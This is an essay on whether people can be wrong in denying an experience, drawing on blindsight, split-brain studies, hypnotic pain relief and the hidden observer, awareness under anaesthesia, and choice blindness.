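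The researchers could infer awareness in the blind field from the eye measurements even when task performance suggested there was none. One patient described what he noticed there as "movement" and "vibration". The researchers also recorded magnetic signals from his brain and report that the eye measurements were linked to activity in the visual cortex.

Failing to press a key isn't the same as denying an experience, though, and a patient may have felt a vibration without being able to tell that the picture was red. Earlier studies had also found that the pupils of patients with blindsight respond to things in the blind field. A change in pupil size after a patient says "nothing" therefore can't show by itself that the patient was wrong. The evidence would be more convincing if the patient's eyes responded as they did when the patient reported awareness, and didn't respond that way to pictures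 the patient could only guess about.

### Denied touch

Changing the question can also affect what people report feeling. *Feeling touches in someone else's hand* (Bottini, Bisiach and colleagues, 2002) describes a woman with somatoparaphrenia, a delusion in which patients typically believe that one of their limbs belongs to someone else. She perceived almost no touch in her left hand when the researchers asked about it as her own. When they touched the same hand but told her to report touches to her niece's hand, her perception of touch recovered dramatically.

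Her brain must have been receiving signals from the hand all along, and those signals could lead to a spoken report. It's less clear whether she felt the touches while she was denying them. If she believed the hand was her niece's, "no" was a sensible answer to a question about touches on her own hand, and her only mistake was about whose hand it was.

Bottini and colleagues instead think her belief about the hand conflicted with her ability to perceive touch on it, and that the new instruction temporarily removed the conflict. This suggests the instruction changed what she could feel. If so, her earlier denials were true, because a touch she couldn't connect with her own body produced no experience.

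The remaining possibility is that she felt every touch but didn't recognise the feeling as hers, and could report it only when the researchers let her attribute it to someone else. That would be a false denial, and a more striking one than G.Y.'s, because the sensation was apparently clear enough for her to report without a scale or a forced choice. To settle this, the researchers would have to ask her whether she had felt anything at all, without mentioning whose hand it was.

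## Whose denial is it when the two hemispheres are disconnected?

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes TJ, a 52-year-old woman who also denied feeling things in her left hand. When researchers blindfolded her and put an object in that hand, she repeatedly insisted that she felt nothing. But when they lightly touched one of her fingers, she could point to the spot with the thumb of the same hand. She got all 26 of these trials right across both hands, so she hadn't lost sensation in the left one.

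Almost three years earlier, surgeons had cut TJ's corpus callosum, the main connection between the hemispheres, to stop her epileptic seizures from spreading from one to the other. The operation is rare. In Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence*, Michael Gazzaniga, who ran many of the best-known experiments on split-brain patients, counted only ten who had been well tested.

### What each hemisphere receives

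Visual information from the left of the point where a person is looking goes to the right hemisphere, and information from the right of it goes to the left hemisphere. Touch signals from each hand also go mainly to the opposite hemisphere, which controls that hand's fingers. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. In a healthy brain this division causes no trouble, because the corpus callosum carries information between the hemispheres through more than 200 million nerve fibres.

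After the operation, a picture flashed on the left reaches the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand but usually can't produce speech. The flash has to be short, or the patient's eyes will move and both hemispheres will receive the picture. Outside the laboratory, patients move their eyes and heads all the time, which is one reason they seem so normal.

The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter describes a typical trial in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, on The Brains Blog. The patient looks at the centre of a screen while the word KEY flashes on the left and RING on the right. When the experimenter asks what he saw, he says "ring". He either denies having seen anything on the left or says he doesn't know what it was. The experimenter then shows him pictures of a key, a ring and a keyring, and asks him to point to what he saw. He picks the ring with his right hand and the key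 with his left, but never picks the keyring.

Once he sees the card his left hand chose, he will say it shows a key. He may work out that the word on the left must have been KEY. Schechter compares this to learning what another person saw by watching them point to a picture of it.

The trial directly shows that information about the word guided the patient's left hand but not his speech. As with blindsight, that information may have been unconscious. Saying that the right hemisphere saw the key and the left hemisphere denied it treats the hemispheres as two observers, and researchers disagree about whether they are.

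The case for experience is stronger here than in most cases of blindsight. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, point out that patients can match pictures in the left visual field with written or spoken words and with related objects, and can remember the pictures for later comparison. They doubt that anyone could do all this without consciousness in the right hemisphere. Their inference is reasonable, but it depends on assumptions about what unconscious processing can do, as the dispute about G.Y. did.

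### The chicken and the shovel

Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left. The patient then chose from a row of pictures in full view, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel presumably matched the snow scene, but when Gazzaniga asked him to explain his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

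Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that produces explanations for whatever the person does, including acts that the left hemisphere didn't start. When he briefly showed another patient's right hemisphere a command to laugh, she laughed and explained, "You guys are so funny!" TJ did something similar when she couldn't arrange coloured cubes into a simple square with her right hand. She blamed her vision, but then copied five out of six patterns correctly with her left hand. Gazzaniga writes that the left hemisphere will never answer "I don't know", although Schechter says that patients sometimes do.

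The remark about the chicken shed is a clear case of confabulation, but it is a false account of why the patient's hand moved, not a denial of an experience. He could see the shovel and had to explain a choice whose real cause was unavailable to his speech, so he invented a reason, as healthy people also do. A patient who says "I saw nothing on the left" may have no better information, but is not inventing an explanation.

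In another experiment, Gazzaniga used a picture to trigger a negative mood through a patient's right hemisphere. She denied seeing anything, then said that she was upset and that the experimenter was upsetting her. She was probably right that she was upset, since emotional effects can spread between the disconnected hemispheres, but she was wrong about the cause. We can't tell from either fact whether she was wrong to say she had seen nothing.

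The interpreter is supposed to fill gaps, so if it were responsible for what patients say about the left half of the screen, we might expect them to invent a picture there, and they usually don't. This weakens the argument that if the interpreter makes patients unreliable about their reasons, we should also distrust what they say about their experiences. The interpreter could still contribute to a denial by drawing an inference. People normally assume that they would know if something had appeared in front of them, so a patient with no information about the left side may infer that nothing was there.

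### Patients who report both sides

Some split-brain patients don't make the usual denial. In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. Both could report that something had appeared, and where, anywhere in the visual field. It made no difference whether they answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right hand, even on trials where they were highly confident. But they couldn't compare a shape on the left with one on the right, so their perception was still partly divided.

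Other patients may have this ability too. In *Split-Brain*, a joint review by researchers from both sides of the dispute, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) conclude that every patient tested up to then could detect and locate things across the whole visual field. They suggest that patients in the older experiments who said they saw "nothing" may have meant that they saw something but couldn't identify or name it. If so, their answers were misleading, but they weren't denying all experience. G.Y.'s denials also depended on how researchers worded the question.

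Pinto's group take their results to show that cutting the corpus callosum doesn't create two conscious perceivers. Volz and colleagues offer three other explanations:

- One hemisphere may pass information to the other by cross-cueing, which means producing some small sign, such as a slight movement of the eyes or face, that the other hemisphere can pick up.
- Either hemisphere may be able to control either arm well enough to point.
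- Rough information about location may cross through deeper parts of the brain, which the surgeons leave intact.

Cross-cueing, unlike the second explanation, can account for spoken answers, as an experiment from 1971 shows. A patient called L.B. could correctly name numbers from 2 to 9 flashed on the left, but he took longer to name the larger ones. He admitted that he was counting under his breath until one "stood out". He reached his answers through a signal from the other half of his brain, but it isn't clear whether that signal travelled through his muscles or through deeper nerve connections.

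A patient who says "something flashed on the left" may likewise be going by a cue. They could then be highly confident, and correct, without having seen the flash in the way they see things on the right. Pinto's group replied that the patient pointed to targets just as quickly when information had to cross between hemispheres, which is hard to explain if the patient was relying on a slow trick. Volz and colleagues answered that the patients had been practising for many years, and that Pinto's group didn't publish reaction times for the spoken answers, where a delay would be most telling.

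The two sides describe even the results differently. Volz and colleagues say that only location, not identity, crossed between the hemispheres, as cross-cueing would predict. Pinto's group report that patients also recognised identity well above chance, whichever way they answered. Reaction times and recordings of eye and muscle movements would help more than further argument about confidence ratings.

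### Complete and partial cuts

Discover notes that Pinto's two patients had surgery decades before the tests, so their brains may have developed new ways to exchange information. Bekir's group tested TJ and two others with a complete cut, NR and LJ, between six months and about three years after surgery. All three showed the classic disconnection.

The clearest evidence came from touch. When the researchers touched a finger on one hand and asked for the matching place on the other, TJ was right on four of 30 trials, NR on three of eight and LJ on none of three. All three did much better when they answered with the hand that had been touched. NR and TJ could usually say how many fingers the experimenter was holding up on the right, but not on the left.

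A fourth patient, BT, still had about a centimetre of his corpus callosum at the back. Fernandez (2025) explains in *New findings in split-brain science* that the surgeon had intended to cut all of it but stopped when an artery became congested. Six years later, BT got all ten touch trials right on the same hand and all ten across hands, and he could count fingers on both sides. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) report scans consistent with these results, showing widespread coordination between the hemispheres in patients with partial cuts and severe disruption only in those with complete ones.

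A single answer could change how some of the scores are classified. NR named three out of five objects in his left hand, which the researchers counted as no better than chance, while BT named four out of five, which they counted as success. The difference in locating touches is much larger and doesn't depend on one lucky guess.

These results conflict with Pinto's less than they seem to. Counting fingers requires a patient to identify what is there, and Bekir's group didn't report asking whether TJ could tell if anything was on the left. The touch results are harder to reconcile with unified control, because those patients couldn't transfer even the location of a touch from one hemisphere to the other.

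More direct evidence came in March 2026, when both sides spoke at the same symposium. According to the abstracts in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Michael Miller reported that some of the new patients showed no sign of unified control when they did a computerised version of Pinto's task with eye tracking. Edward de Haan presented the two earlier patients again and drew the opposite conclusion.

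Both may be right about their own patients. People differ in how much language the right hemisphere supports and in which smaller connections survive, and decades of practice could teach someone to report what they couldn't report soon after surgery. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same patients for years, which Miller's team has begun to do. For now, it seems safe to say that a complete cut leaves some patients unable to report things they can still respond to with the left hand.

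### Two streams of experience

Volz's group favours the interpretation that the right hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness, separate from the one that controls speech. On this view, in the trial with KEY and RING, the right hemisphere's stream includes seeing KEY and the speaking stream includes seeing RING. When the patient says he saw nothing on the left, his statement expresses the speaking stream and is true of it.

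Whether the denial is also true of the patient depends on what "I" refers to. If each stream belongs to a different subject, the speaker is right. Schechter thinks a split-brain patient has two minds but is still one person. If "I" refers to that whole person, the denial is false, because the person did see KEY. But on either view, no one has introspected badly, because the process that formed the spoken judgement had no access to the experience of seeing KEY.

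A spoken denial would then be worthless as evidence about the other stream, because the patient would say "nothing" whatever that stream contained.

Two experiments that Volz and colleagues cite suggest that the hemispheres can work separately at the same time. In one, patients remembered two sequences of patterns, one on each side, and could match either to a later sequence, while healthy volunteers couldn't remember both. In the other, patients searched for a target about twice as fast when the researchers divided the items between the two halves of the visual field, while healthy volunteers were no faster. But de Haan and colleagues note that healthy brains also run many unconscious processes in parallel, so separate processing doesn't establish separate experience.

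Patients also say they feel no different after the operation. De Haan and colleagues think a conscious right hemisphere would have made itself known somehow. But the patients' statements are poor evidence against one, because they come from the same source as the denials. We should expect the stream of consciousness that speaks to feel complete even if there is a second one.

Patients also occasionally show signs of conflict. In *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*, Koch describes a video of a woman whose doctor asked how many seizures she had had since surgery. Her right hand raised two fingers, and her left hand reached over and pushed them down. Later she held up three fingers on the right and one on the left, and the hands began to fight. She said her left hand often did things on its own. A second conscious agent might behave this way, but one dramatic case can't show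 that other patients have one.

Koch uses integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, to argue that TJ and the other patients with complete cuts have two minds and BT has one. The new results fit his prediction, but they measure how much information crosses between the hemispheres. Someone who doesn't already accept the theory needn't conclude anything from them about the number of minds.

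### One stream that switches

Tim Bayne has proposed that a split-brain patient has only one stream of consciousness, which switches between the hemispheres as attention shifts. On this view, the stream depends on the left hemisphere when the experimenter asks a spoken question, but may move to the right hemisphere when the patient reaches for a card with the left hand.

Whether the denial is true then depends on where the stream was when the word flashed. If it was in the left hemisphere, the patient did not experience KEY, so "I saw nothing" is true, and the left hand later relied on information that had been unconscious when the word appeared. If the stream was in the right hemisphere and then switched, the denial is false. The patient saw KEY but could no longer access the memory when speaking, and might be able to report the experience a moment later with the left hand.

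Gazzaniga provides some support for this view. He writes that split-brain patients seem to have a single system for spatial attention, so they can't attend to two distant places at once. De Haan and colleagues also mention that the P300, a brain response that may reflect conscious processing of a target, was smaller when targets appeared on both sides than when there was only one, as if the hemispheres were sharing something.

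The experiments on memory and visual search count against this view, since both hemispheres appeared to do demanding work at the same time. If a defender replies that only one side was conscious, they must accept that someone can remember and match a whole sequence of patterns unconsciously. That weakens the original reason for thinking the left hand's choice of the key involved any experience.

### One subject with divided perception

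Pinto's group describe a third possibility, in which one subject experiences both halves of the visual field and controls the whole body but can't combine what is on the two sides. *Conscious unity, split perception* (Oxford University Press) summarises this view in its title. De Haan and colleagues compare the subject's experience to watching a film with the sound out of step with the picture.

If this is right, and a patient really means to deny having any experience on the left, the denial is false, because the subject who speaks is the same one who saw the word. That would be the kind of error at issue here, and a much more serious one than an invented story about a shovel. But Pinto's patients don't provide an example, since they said they could see things on the left.

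Supporters of this interpretation could say that TJ felt the object but couldn't put the feeling into words. De Haan and colleagues suggest something similar for split-brain patients in general, following a theory that experience doesn't depend on the ability to report it. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* describes a similar view held by some philosophers, that a patient's experience stays unified while the patient's access to it is divided.

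If each patient is a single subject, then in the older experiments that subject would sincerely say aloud that they had not seen a word while using their left hand to answer a question about what it was. This is awkward because people who hold inconsistent beliefs can usually notice the conflict when someone points it out. It is easier to believe in a single subject when the voice and both hands agree, as they did in Pinto's patients.

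Schechter and Bayne (2021), in *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, distinguish acting as one agent from having one unified experience. They argue that even if Pinto's patient D.D.C. acts as one agent, the results are hard to reconcile with fully unified experience. His consciousness may be only partly unified. For instance, he might have one shared experience of a flash on the left and a more detailed experience of its shape that isn't shared. He could then accurately say "Something was there, but I don't know what," but not "I saw nothing."

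Two streams of experience seem the most natural explanation for patients like TJ, provided that the right hemisphere supports experience at all. Partial unity fits Pinto's patients better, because some information reaches speech wherever it comes from. The answer may differ among people who have had the operation.

De Haan and colleagues propose asking patients to make a free choice and signal it by imagining one of several things, while a scanner reads the answer from each hemisphere. If the two hemispheres consistently made unrelated choices, it would be hard to argue that the patient had only one mind. Bekir, Santander and colleagues are adapting such a method for future use with split-brain patients (*Splitting Mental Imagery*, 2026).

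A simpler experiment would clarify TJ's denial. The researchers could touch her left hand on half the trials, do nothing on the rest, and ask her each time to say whether she had felt anything. If her spoken answers distinguished the trials with a touch from those without, her earlier "nothing" probably meant "nothing I can name". If they didn't, the researchers could ask her to answer with her left hand instead. They would have to teach her the task by demonstration, because that hand made the right gesture for only four of 12 spoken commands but copied all nine gestures she was shown.

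## Can pain be present when a person denies it?

A split-brain patient can deny having seen something, yet correctly answer a question about it with the left hand. Some people with intact brains give similarly conflicting answers about pain. *The Dissociation of Consciousness* (Bitter, 2010) recounts a case that the psychologist William James published in 1890. A man was writing "automatically", apparently without knowing what he wrote, and his hand had lost all feeling. When James pricked it hard, the man gave no sign of noticing, but in his writing he accused James of hurting the hand.

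In the 1970s Ernest Hilgard and colleagues at Stanford University studied such conflicts. They hypnotised volunteers, suggested that they would feel no pain, and had them put one arm in ice-cold water. Most said they felt little or no pain, and they looked relaxed. Annenberg Learner's *The Mind Hidden and Divided* (2019) includes a television demonstration of the task, in which two volunteers rated their distress from zero to ten. The volunteer who wasn't hypnotised started at two, reached ten and pulled the hand out. The hypnotised volunteer answered "one" every time.

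Hilgard's team then looked for a second report from the same person. *Pain and Dissociation in the Cold Pressor Test* (2006), a reprint of one of their papers, names two methods, automatic key pressing and automatic talking. In automatic key pressing, volunteers rate the pain by pressing keys, supposedly without knowing it. Orne's *Mechanisms of Hypnotic Pain Control* (1976) describes automatic talking. Hilgard told a deeply hypnotised volunteer that when he put a hand on the volunteer's shoulder, a part of them that was aware of everything would give its own rating. Volunteers who had just said they felt no pain then reported a considerable amount.

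Orne (1980) writes in *Hypnotic Control of Pain* that these hidden ratings were much higher than the spoken ones but lower than the ratings people gave without hypnosis. Bitter adds that the hidden ratings were about what people report when they are relaxed but not hypnotised.

Hilgard called the source of the second report the "hidden observer". He proposed that something like amnesia separates it from the volunteer's ordinary awareness, so the volunteer has information about the pain but can't normally access it. It isn't obvious whether, on this theory, the volunteer feels the pain. As Bitter explains it, the information may go straight into memory without becoming conscious, in which case "I feel no pain" is true. The review *Exploring the Role of Conscious and Unconscious Processes in Hypnosis* instead describes the theory as dividing consciousness into separate streams. If the pain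 is in one of those streams, a person may be in pain while denying it.

### Are the spoken denials sincere?

All of this assumes that hypnotised people mean it when they say they feel no pain, which many observers have doubted. Their heart rate and the electrical conductance of their skin still change as they would in someone in pain, and they sometimes grimace. Around 1850 a commission watched the surgeon James Esdaile operate on six hypnotised patients in India. All six denied any discomfort, but three showed signs of it. Sceptics concluded that the patients were being stoical. Esdaile replied that if they were hiding their pain, they must also have encouraged their friends to come and do the same.

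Later evidence mostly supports Esdaile. Orne mentions a woman who had given birth under hypnosis, moved to another city, and went to great trouble to find another obstetrician who would use it. Some volunteers in pain experiments were willing to repeat the hypnotic part but refused to repeat the part without hypnosis, which is hard to explain if both had hurt equally.

Orne also tested whether the effect comes from wanting or expecting the procedure to work. He took 12 people who responded strongly to hypnosis and 12 who didn't respond. He told the second group that one hand was numb and secretly weakened the electric shocks to it, which convinced them that they could respond too. Both groups then did painful exercise with the blood supply to one arm cut off. Hypnosis greatly increased how long the responsive people could keep going but made little difference to the others, who presumably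 also wanted to do well. A placebo that everyone believed was a painkiller raised the point at which the exercise began to hurt by the same amount in both groups.

That is good evidence of real relief, though it may not require hypnosis. In *Hypnosis, suggestion, and placebo in the reduction of experimental pain* (1989), people given a suggestion of pain relief without hypnosis reported as much relief as responsive people under hypnosis. Brain recordings also suggest that the relief is real. The review *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain* describes a study of 15 people with chronic back pain. Hypnotic suggestion lowered their pain ratings and weakened two of the later electrical responses to painful stimulation, although an earlier response at the front of the brain grew stronger.

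So most of the denials are probably sincere. But real relief can be incomplete, and some of the remaining pain might show up only in the second report.

### Hidden reports follow instructions

The strongest criticism of that idea comes from an experiment that Nicholas Spanos and Hewitt published in 1980. They gave one group of hypnotised volunteers the usual suggestion, that each had a hidden part that was more aware of what was happening. They told a second group that the hidden part was *less* aware. The hidden reports matched the suggestions, indicating more awareness of pain in the first group and less in the second. Spanos and Hewitt concluded that the volunteers were trying to "enact the role of good hypnotic subjects", and had worked out from the instructions what that role required.

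If so, the hidden reports are very weak evidence about pain. Hilgard had told his volunteers that part of them was aware of everything, which strongly hinted that this part should report pain. Volunteers who took the hint would have reported pain whether or not they felt any.

Defenders of Hilgard reply that this proves less than it seems to. Kihlstrom and Barnier (2005), in *The hidden observer*, argue that hypnosis works through the wording of suggestions, so the wording should affect hidden reports even if consciousness does divide. Bitter suggests that the "less aware" instruction might have produced a division, with a hidden part that felt even less than the speaking part. Alternatively, the instruction may have made no sense to the volunteers, who then gave the answer they thought the experimenters wanted. People do that even when they know better. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the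 1950s, about a third of participants went along with a group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line, but nobody takes this as evidence that they couldn't see the line.

These replies each show how Hilgard could still be right, but they also make his theory very hard to test. If a high hidden rating means that a hidden part is in pain and a low one means that a hidden part is numb, no rating could count against the theory. Kihlstrom and Barnier are right that the ratings' sensitivity to wording doesn't show that the hidden observer is an artefact, but it does mean that the ratings alone can't rule that out.

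Researchers have compared hypnotised volunteers with people who don't respond to hypnosis and were asked to fake it. In Hilgard's 1978 study, which put strong pressure on participants to produce a hidden report, about 75% of these simulators and about 50% of the hypnotised volunteers did so. When Nogrady and colleagues reduced the pressure in 1983, none of the simulators produced one, but the hypnotised volunteers still did at about the usual rate of 40%. This suggests the hypnotised volunteers weren't responding only to pressure. They may still have been responding to suggestion, since an experimenter can't ask for a report from a hidden part without mentioning one.

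A further test by Green and colleagues in 2005 compared hypnotised volunteers with simulators and again varied the instructions. Kihlstrom and Barnier object that the researchers screened their volunteers inadequately and departed from Hilgard's technique. They add that the two groups responded very differently to the "less aware" instruction, which doesn't fit well with the idea that both were playing a role. Naish (2005), in *On the inevitability of finding hypnosis‐simulator equivalence*, doubts that such comparisons can help at all. When a suggestion produces the behaviour, simulators have heard it too and can copy it, so a match between the groups doesn't show that the hypnotised volunteers were faking.

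A better argument for Hilgard is that hidden reports can be accurate about things the instructions didn't mention. According to Bitter, volunteers who received varying patterns of painful stimulation could later describe its location, duration and strength. Volunteers in other studies had no practice sessions, so they couldn't have been repeating an earlier rating. If these results are sound, hypnotised people register painful stimuli that they deny feeling. But patients with blindsight can also answer accurately about a stimulus, and that hasn't settled whether they experienced it.

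### What the second report describes

The people who gave hidden reports described pain that they could rate but that didn't bother them. One of Hilgard's volunteers said the hidden part "looks at what is, and doesn't judge it."

Pain normally has a sensory side, which includes its location and intensity, and an unpleasant side, which makes a person want it to stop. The two can occur separately. In pain asymbolia, a neurological condition, patients show no negative emotional reaction even to severe pain. Bitter considers whether hidden reports describe only the sensory side. This would fit Orne's view that the essential part of pain is the experience of hurting, and that without that experience there is no pain, whatever is happening in the body.

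If Orne is right about that, a hypnotised volunteer can truthfully say "it doesn't hurt" even if the hidden report describes a real sensation. Only "I feel nothing at all" would be false. G.Y.'s answers about his blind field raised a similar problem, because he could deny *seeing* something without denying every kind of awareness. Hilgard's volunteers rated "pain", which covers both the sensation and the hurt. It would have helped to ask them, in both the spoken and the hidden reports, to rate separately how strong the sensation was and how much it bothered them.

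If a volunteer does feel something that the spoken report leaves out, Bitter sees the same options as for split-brain patients, including two streams of experience or a single stream that switches. How the volunteer reports the pain affects which explanation is more plausible. In automatic talking, both reports are spoken, so one has to follow the other, and the volunteer's attention may have moved to the pain in between. The first answer could then have been true when the volunteer gave it. Switching is a less natural explanation when someone says "no pain" while writing with the other hand that it hurts, as Orne says some hypnotised people do.

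Tim Bayne, who agrees with Spanos's interpretation, finds it unclear how hypnosis could divide a person's consciousness, since it involves no surgery. Bitter answers that we can establish that something happens before we know how, and that a change in brain function might be enough. That's fair, but in split-brain patients, the surgery gives us an independent reason to expect that one part of the patient lacks information another part has. For hypnosis, the main reason to believe in a barrier is the pair of conflicting reports that the barrier is supposed to explain.

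The effect is also uncommon, occurring in perhaps one person in twenty. Highly hypnotisable people make up 10–15% of the population, and only about 40% of them produce a hidden report. Hilgard's experiments therefore give some reason to think that a few people register pain they sincerely deny, but much weaker reason to think that they feel it.

### Curare

Doctors have also been wrong about pain because they trusted a patient's stillness over what the patient told them. They once mistook curare, a drug that paralyses the muscles, for an anaesthetic, even after patients protested that they had been fully aware and in agony during surgery. Allen-Hermanson, citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, mentions the case in *Introspection, Anton's Syndrome, and Human Echolocation* as a warning about what can happen when experts stop believing people's reports of their own experience.

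This is a good warning, and it applies most directly to people who say they are in pain. The patients had wounds that would normally hurt, and they said the wounds had hurt. The only evidence against them was that they hadn't moved, which the drug fully explained. Someone who denies being in pain is in a different position, so we can believe nearly every report of pain and still think some denials are mistaken.

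The curare patients could complain only because they remembered. If doctors had also given them a drug that stopped them forming memories, they could have suffered just as much and said afterwards they had felt nothing.

### Asking during the operation

Modern anaesthesia often combines a drug that makes the patient unconscious with another that relaxes the muscles. If the first drug isn't strong enough, the patient may be awake and unable to show it. Anaesthetists usually find out by asking patients after they have recovered, but this misses any experience they have forgotten.

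*Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* describes the isolated forearm technique, which Tunstall introduced in the 1970s as a way to question patients during an operation. Before giving the muscle relaxant, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm to stop blood from carrying the drug into it. The patient can still move that hand, and the anaesthetist asks the patient to squeeze.

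Richard Lennertz and colleagues used it in 338 patients aged 18 to 40 at ten hospitals, shortly after a doctor had placed a breathing tube in the patient's windpipe. Thirty-seven patients (11%) responded, and about half of them indicated that they were in pain, according to Medical Brief. So roughly one in 20 of all the patients signalled pain while they were supposed to be unconscious. Women responded more often than men (13% against 6%), according to PAINWeek.

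None of the patients later remembered the commands. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022) reports that one of the 338 clearly recalled the experience of surgery. It also reports that patients were less likely to respond if the anaesthetist kept giving anaesthetic until the tube was in. We would expect this if the patients who responded weren't deeply enough anaesthetised.

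Other studies have found both lower and higher rates. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, an earlier multicentre study by Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues, also tested patients just after the tube went in. The review *General Anesthesia* gives its result as 5%, with a higher rate in younger patients, and notes that the researchers considered this figure conservative. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* cites a combined analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (35%) responded at some point. Those studies covered more of the operation than the few minutes around intubation, so the 11% is not a good estimate of how many patients respond at some point during surgery.

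A squeeze doesn't prove that the patient was conscious. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia* points out that patients in these studies don't spontaneously move the free hand to alert anyone, which is surprising if they are awake and suffering. Perhaps a lightly anaesthetised brain can carry out a simple command without experiencing anything. But patients may also be too drowsy or confused to think of signalling, or not realise that one hand still works. Answering a question about pain also requires more than a reflex, because the patient has to understand the question and answer according to how they feel. At least some of the patients who signalled pain were probably feeling it.

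### Why forgetting matters

The argument that these patients weren't in pain, because they remembered none, is much less convincing for a patient who answered a question than for one who showed only bodily reactions. Orne was describing the second kind of patient when he wrote in 1980 that if someone under the anaesthetic thiopental grimaces and writhes but stays asleep and remembers no pain on waking, "it seems inappropriate to speak of his having had pain". His view is reasonable for such patients.

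Forming a memory is a separate process from having an experience, and drugs can affect them separately. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes experiments with etomidate, an anaesthetic that normally impairs memory in mice. Mice that lacked one part of a brain receptor became just as sedated as normal mice, but their memory was unaffected. So the drug seems to cause amnesia partly through a mechanism it doesn't need for sedation. *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia* similarly distinguishes whether patients have an experience, which the depth of anaesthesia determines, from whether they can store and retrieve it.

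The 2022 figures show how little a denial the next day can tell us about whether a patient was in pain. Suppose 18 of the 338 patients (5.3%) were in pain. If all 338 later deny it, the chance that any one of them was in pain is still 5.3%. If the one patient who remembered the surgery was among the 18, and so reported the pain, the chance for each of the others falls only to 5.0%. Pain is still improbable for any one patient, but that is because few patients signalled pain in the first place.

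The patients who signalled pain apparently knew that they were in pain and said so in the only way they could. Their later denials were wrong because they didn't remember the pain, not because they were bad at introspection. The same may have happened to some of the people who couldn't recall a weak arm after doctors anaesthetised half of the brain. A careful patient would say "I don't remember any pain", which is true, rather than "I didn't have any".

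People can forget pain that starts while they are still awake. The anaesthetic propofol often stings as it enters the vein. In *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain*, researchers questioned 1,043 patients the day after surgery in 2025. Only 102 (9.8%) remembered pain from the injection, although many more had reacted as if it hurt. Those who had reacted were no more likely to remember pain. If the reactions showed real pain, most of it left no memory. But a patient can pull an arm away by reflex while losing consciousness, so some of those who reacted may have felt no pain. The researchers could have distinguished these possibilities by asking patients during the injection whether it hurt.

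Researchers have also tried to recover missing experiences after surgery. Annenberg Learner describes experiments in which anaesthetists spoke negative messages to patients during operations. None of the patients reported any awareness afterwards, but under hypnosis some gave an almost word-for-word account. Even an accurate account shows only that the brain stored the words, since people can retain information they never consciously experienced. Hypnosis also encourages people to produce what the hypnotist is looking for, as the dispute over hidden reports showed. A squeeze of the hand during the operation is better evidence because it doesn't depend on memory or hypnosis.

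## How well do healthy people know their own reasons and experiences?

People who are not brain-damaged, hypnotised or drugged also give false accounts of their own minds. In the 1970s, researchers posing as consumer surveyors asked shoppers in a mall to compare four pairs of nylon stockings that were actually identical. Shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by about four to one, but when asked why, nobody mentioned the stockings' position, according to *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*.

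Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, used results like this to argue that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices and judgements. On their view, shoppers explain a choice using general ideas about why people buy stockings. A shopper who praises the fabric may feel that they are reporting their own reason, but a bystander could have given the same one. If they are right, Gazzaniga's left-hemisphere interpreter would be an extreme case of something everybody does.

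But the position of the stockings isn't a state of mind. Shoppers could find out that it matters only by knowing what other people chose, and only the researchers had those figures. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) re-examines the case and argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection is supposed to be about. The right-hand pair may have looked best to the people who chose it. If so, "this pair looks nicer" accurately reported how the stockings seemed to them, and they were wrong only about why.

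Nisbett and Wilson's *The Halo Effect* (1977) describes another experiment, in which people watched one of two filmed interviews with a college instructor who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm and friendly in one and cold and distant in the other. People who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Anyone in the second group who thought they disliked him because of his accent may have had cause and effect backwards, but they were presumably right that the accent irritated them.

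### Defending a choice one didn't make

Choice blindness looks like a more serious failure, because people seem to lose track of what they chose. In the first experiment, participants looked at photographs of two faces, picked the more attractive one and then explained their choice. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants pointed out the swap only 13% of the time. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that others have replicated the effect in various domains. People often invent reasons for preferring the option they turned down, and seconds later they may like it more.

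In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues suspected that many of these people notice the switch and say nothing. They showed 41 people 30 pairs of colour photographs and asked which of each pair had scored higher in a photography contest. On eight trials, the computer then displayed the rejected photograph for five seconds, and the participant had to explain why they had chosen it. The researchers didn't tell participants to look out for mistakes. They also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised.

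Participants mentioned 56% of the switches at the time. Afterwards the researchers told them about the switches, gave them a sheet showing all 30 pairs and asked which ones had been switched. Participants picked out 83% of the switches they hadn't mentioned, and wrongly picked about 3% of the other pairs. Their pupils had also widened more after a switch than after an ordinary trial, even when they said nothing about it.

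The memory test doesn't prove that people noticed the switch at the time, because someone who remembers choosing one photograph and explaining another can work it out later. The pupil measurements were taken at the time, but a pupil might also widen in response to a mismatch that the person never consciously notices. More convincingly, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the changed pictures when the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything special, before revealing the purpose of the experiment.

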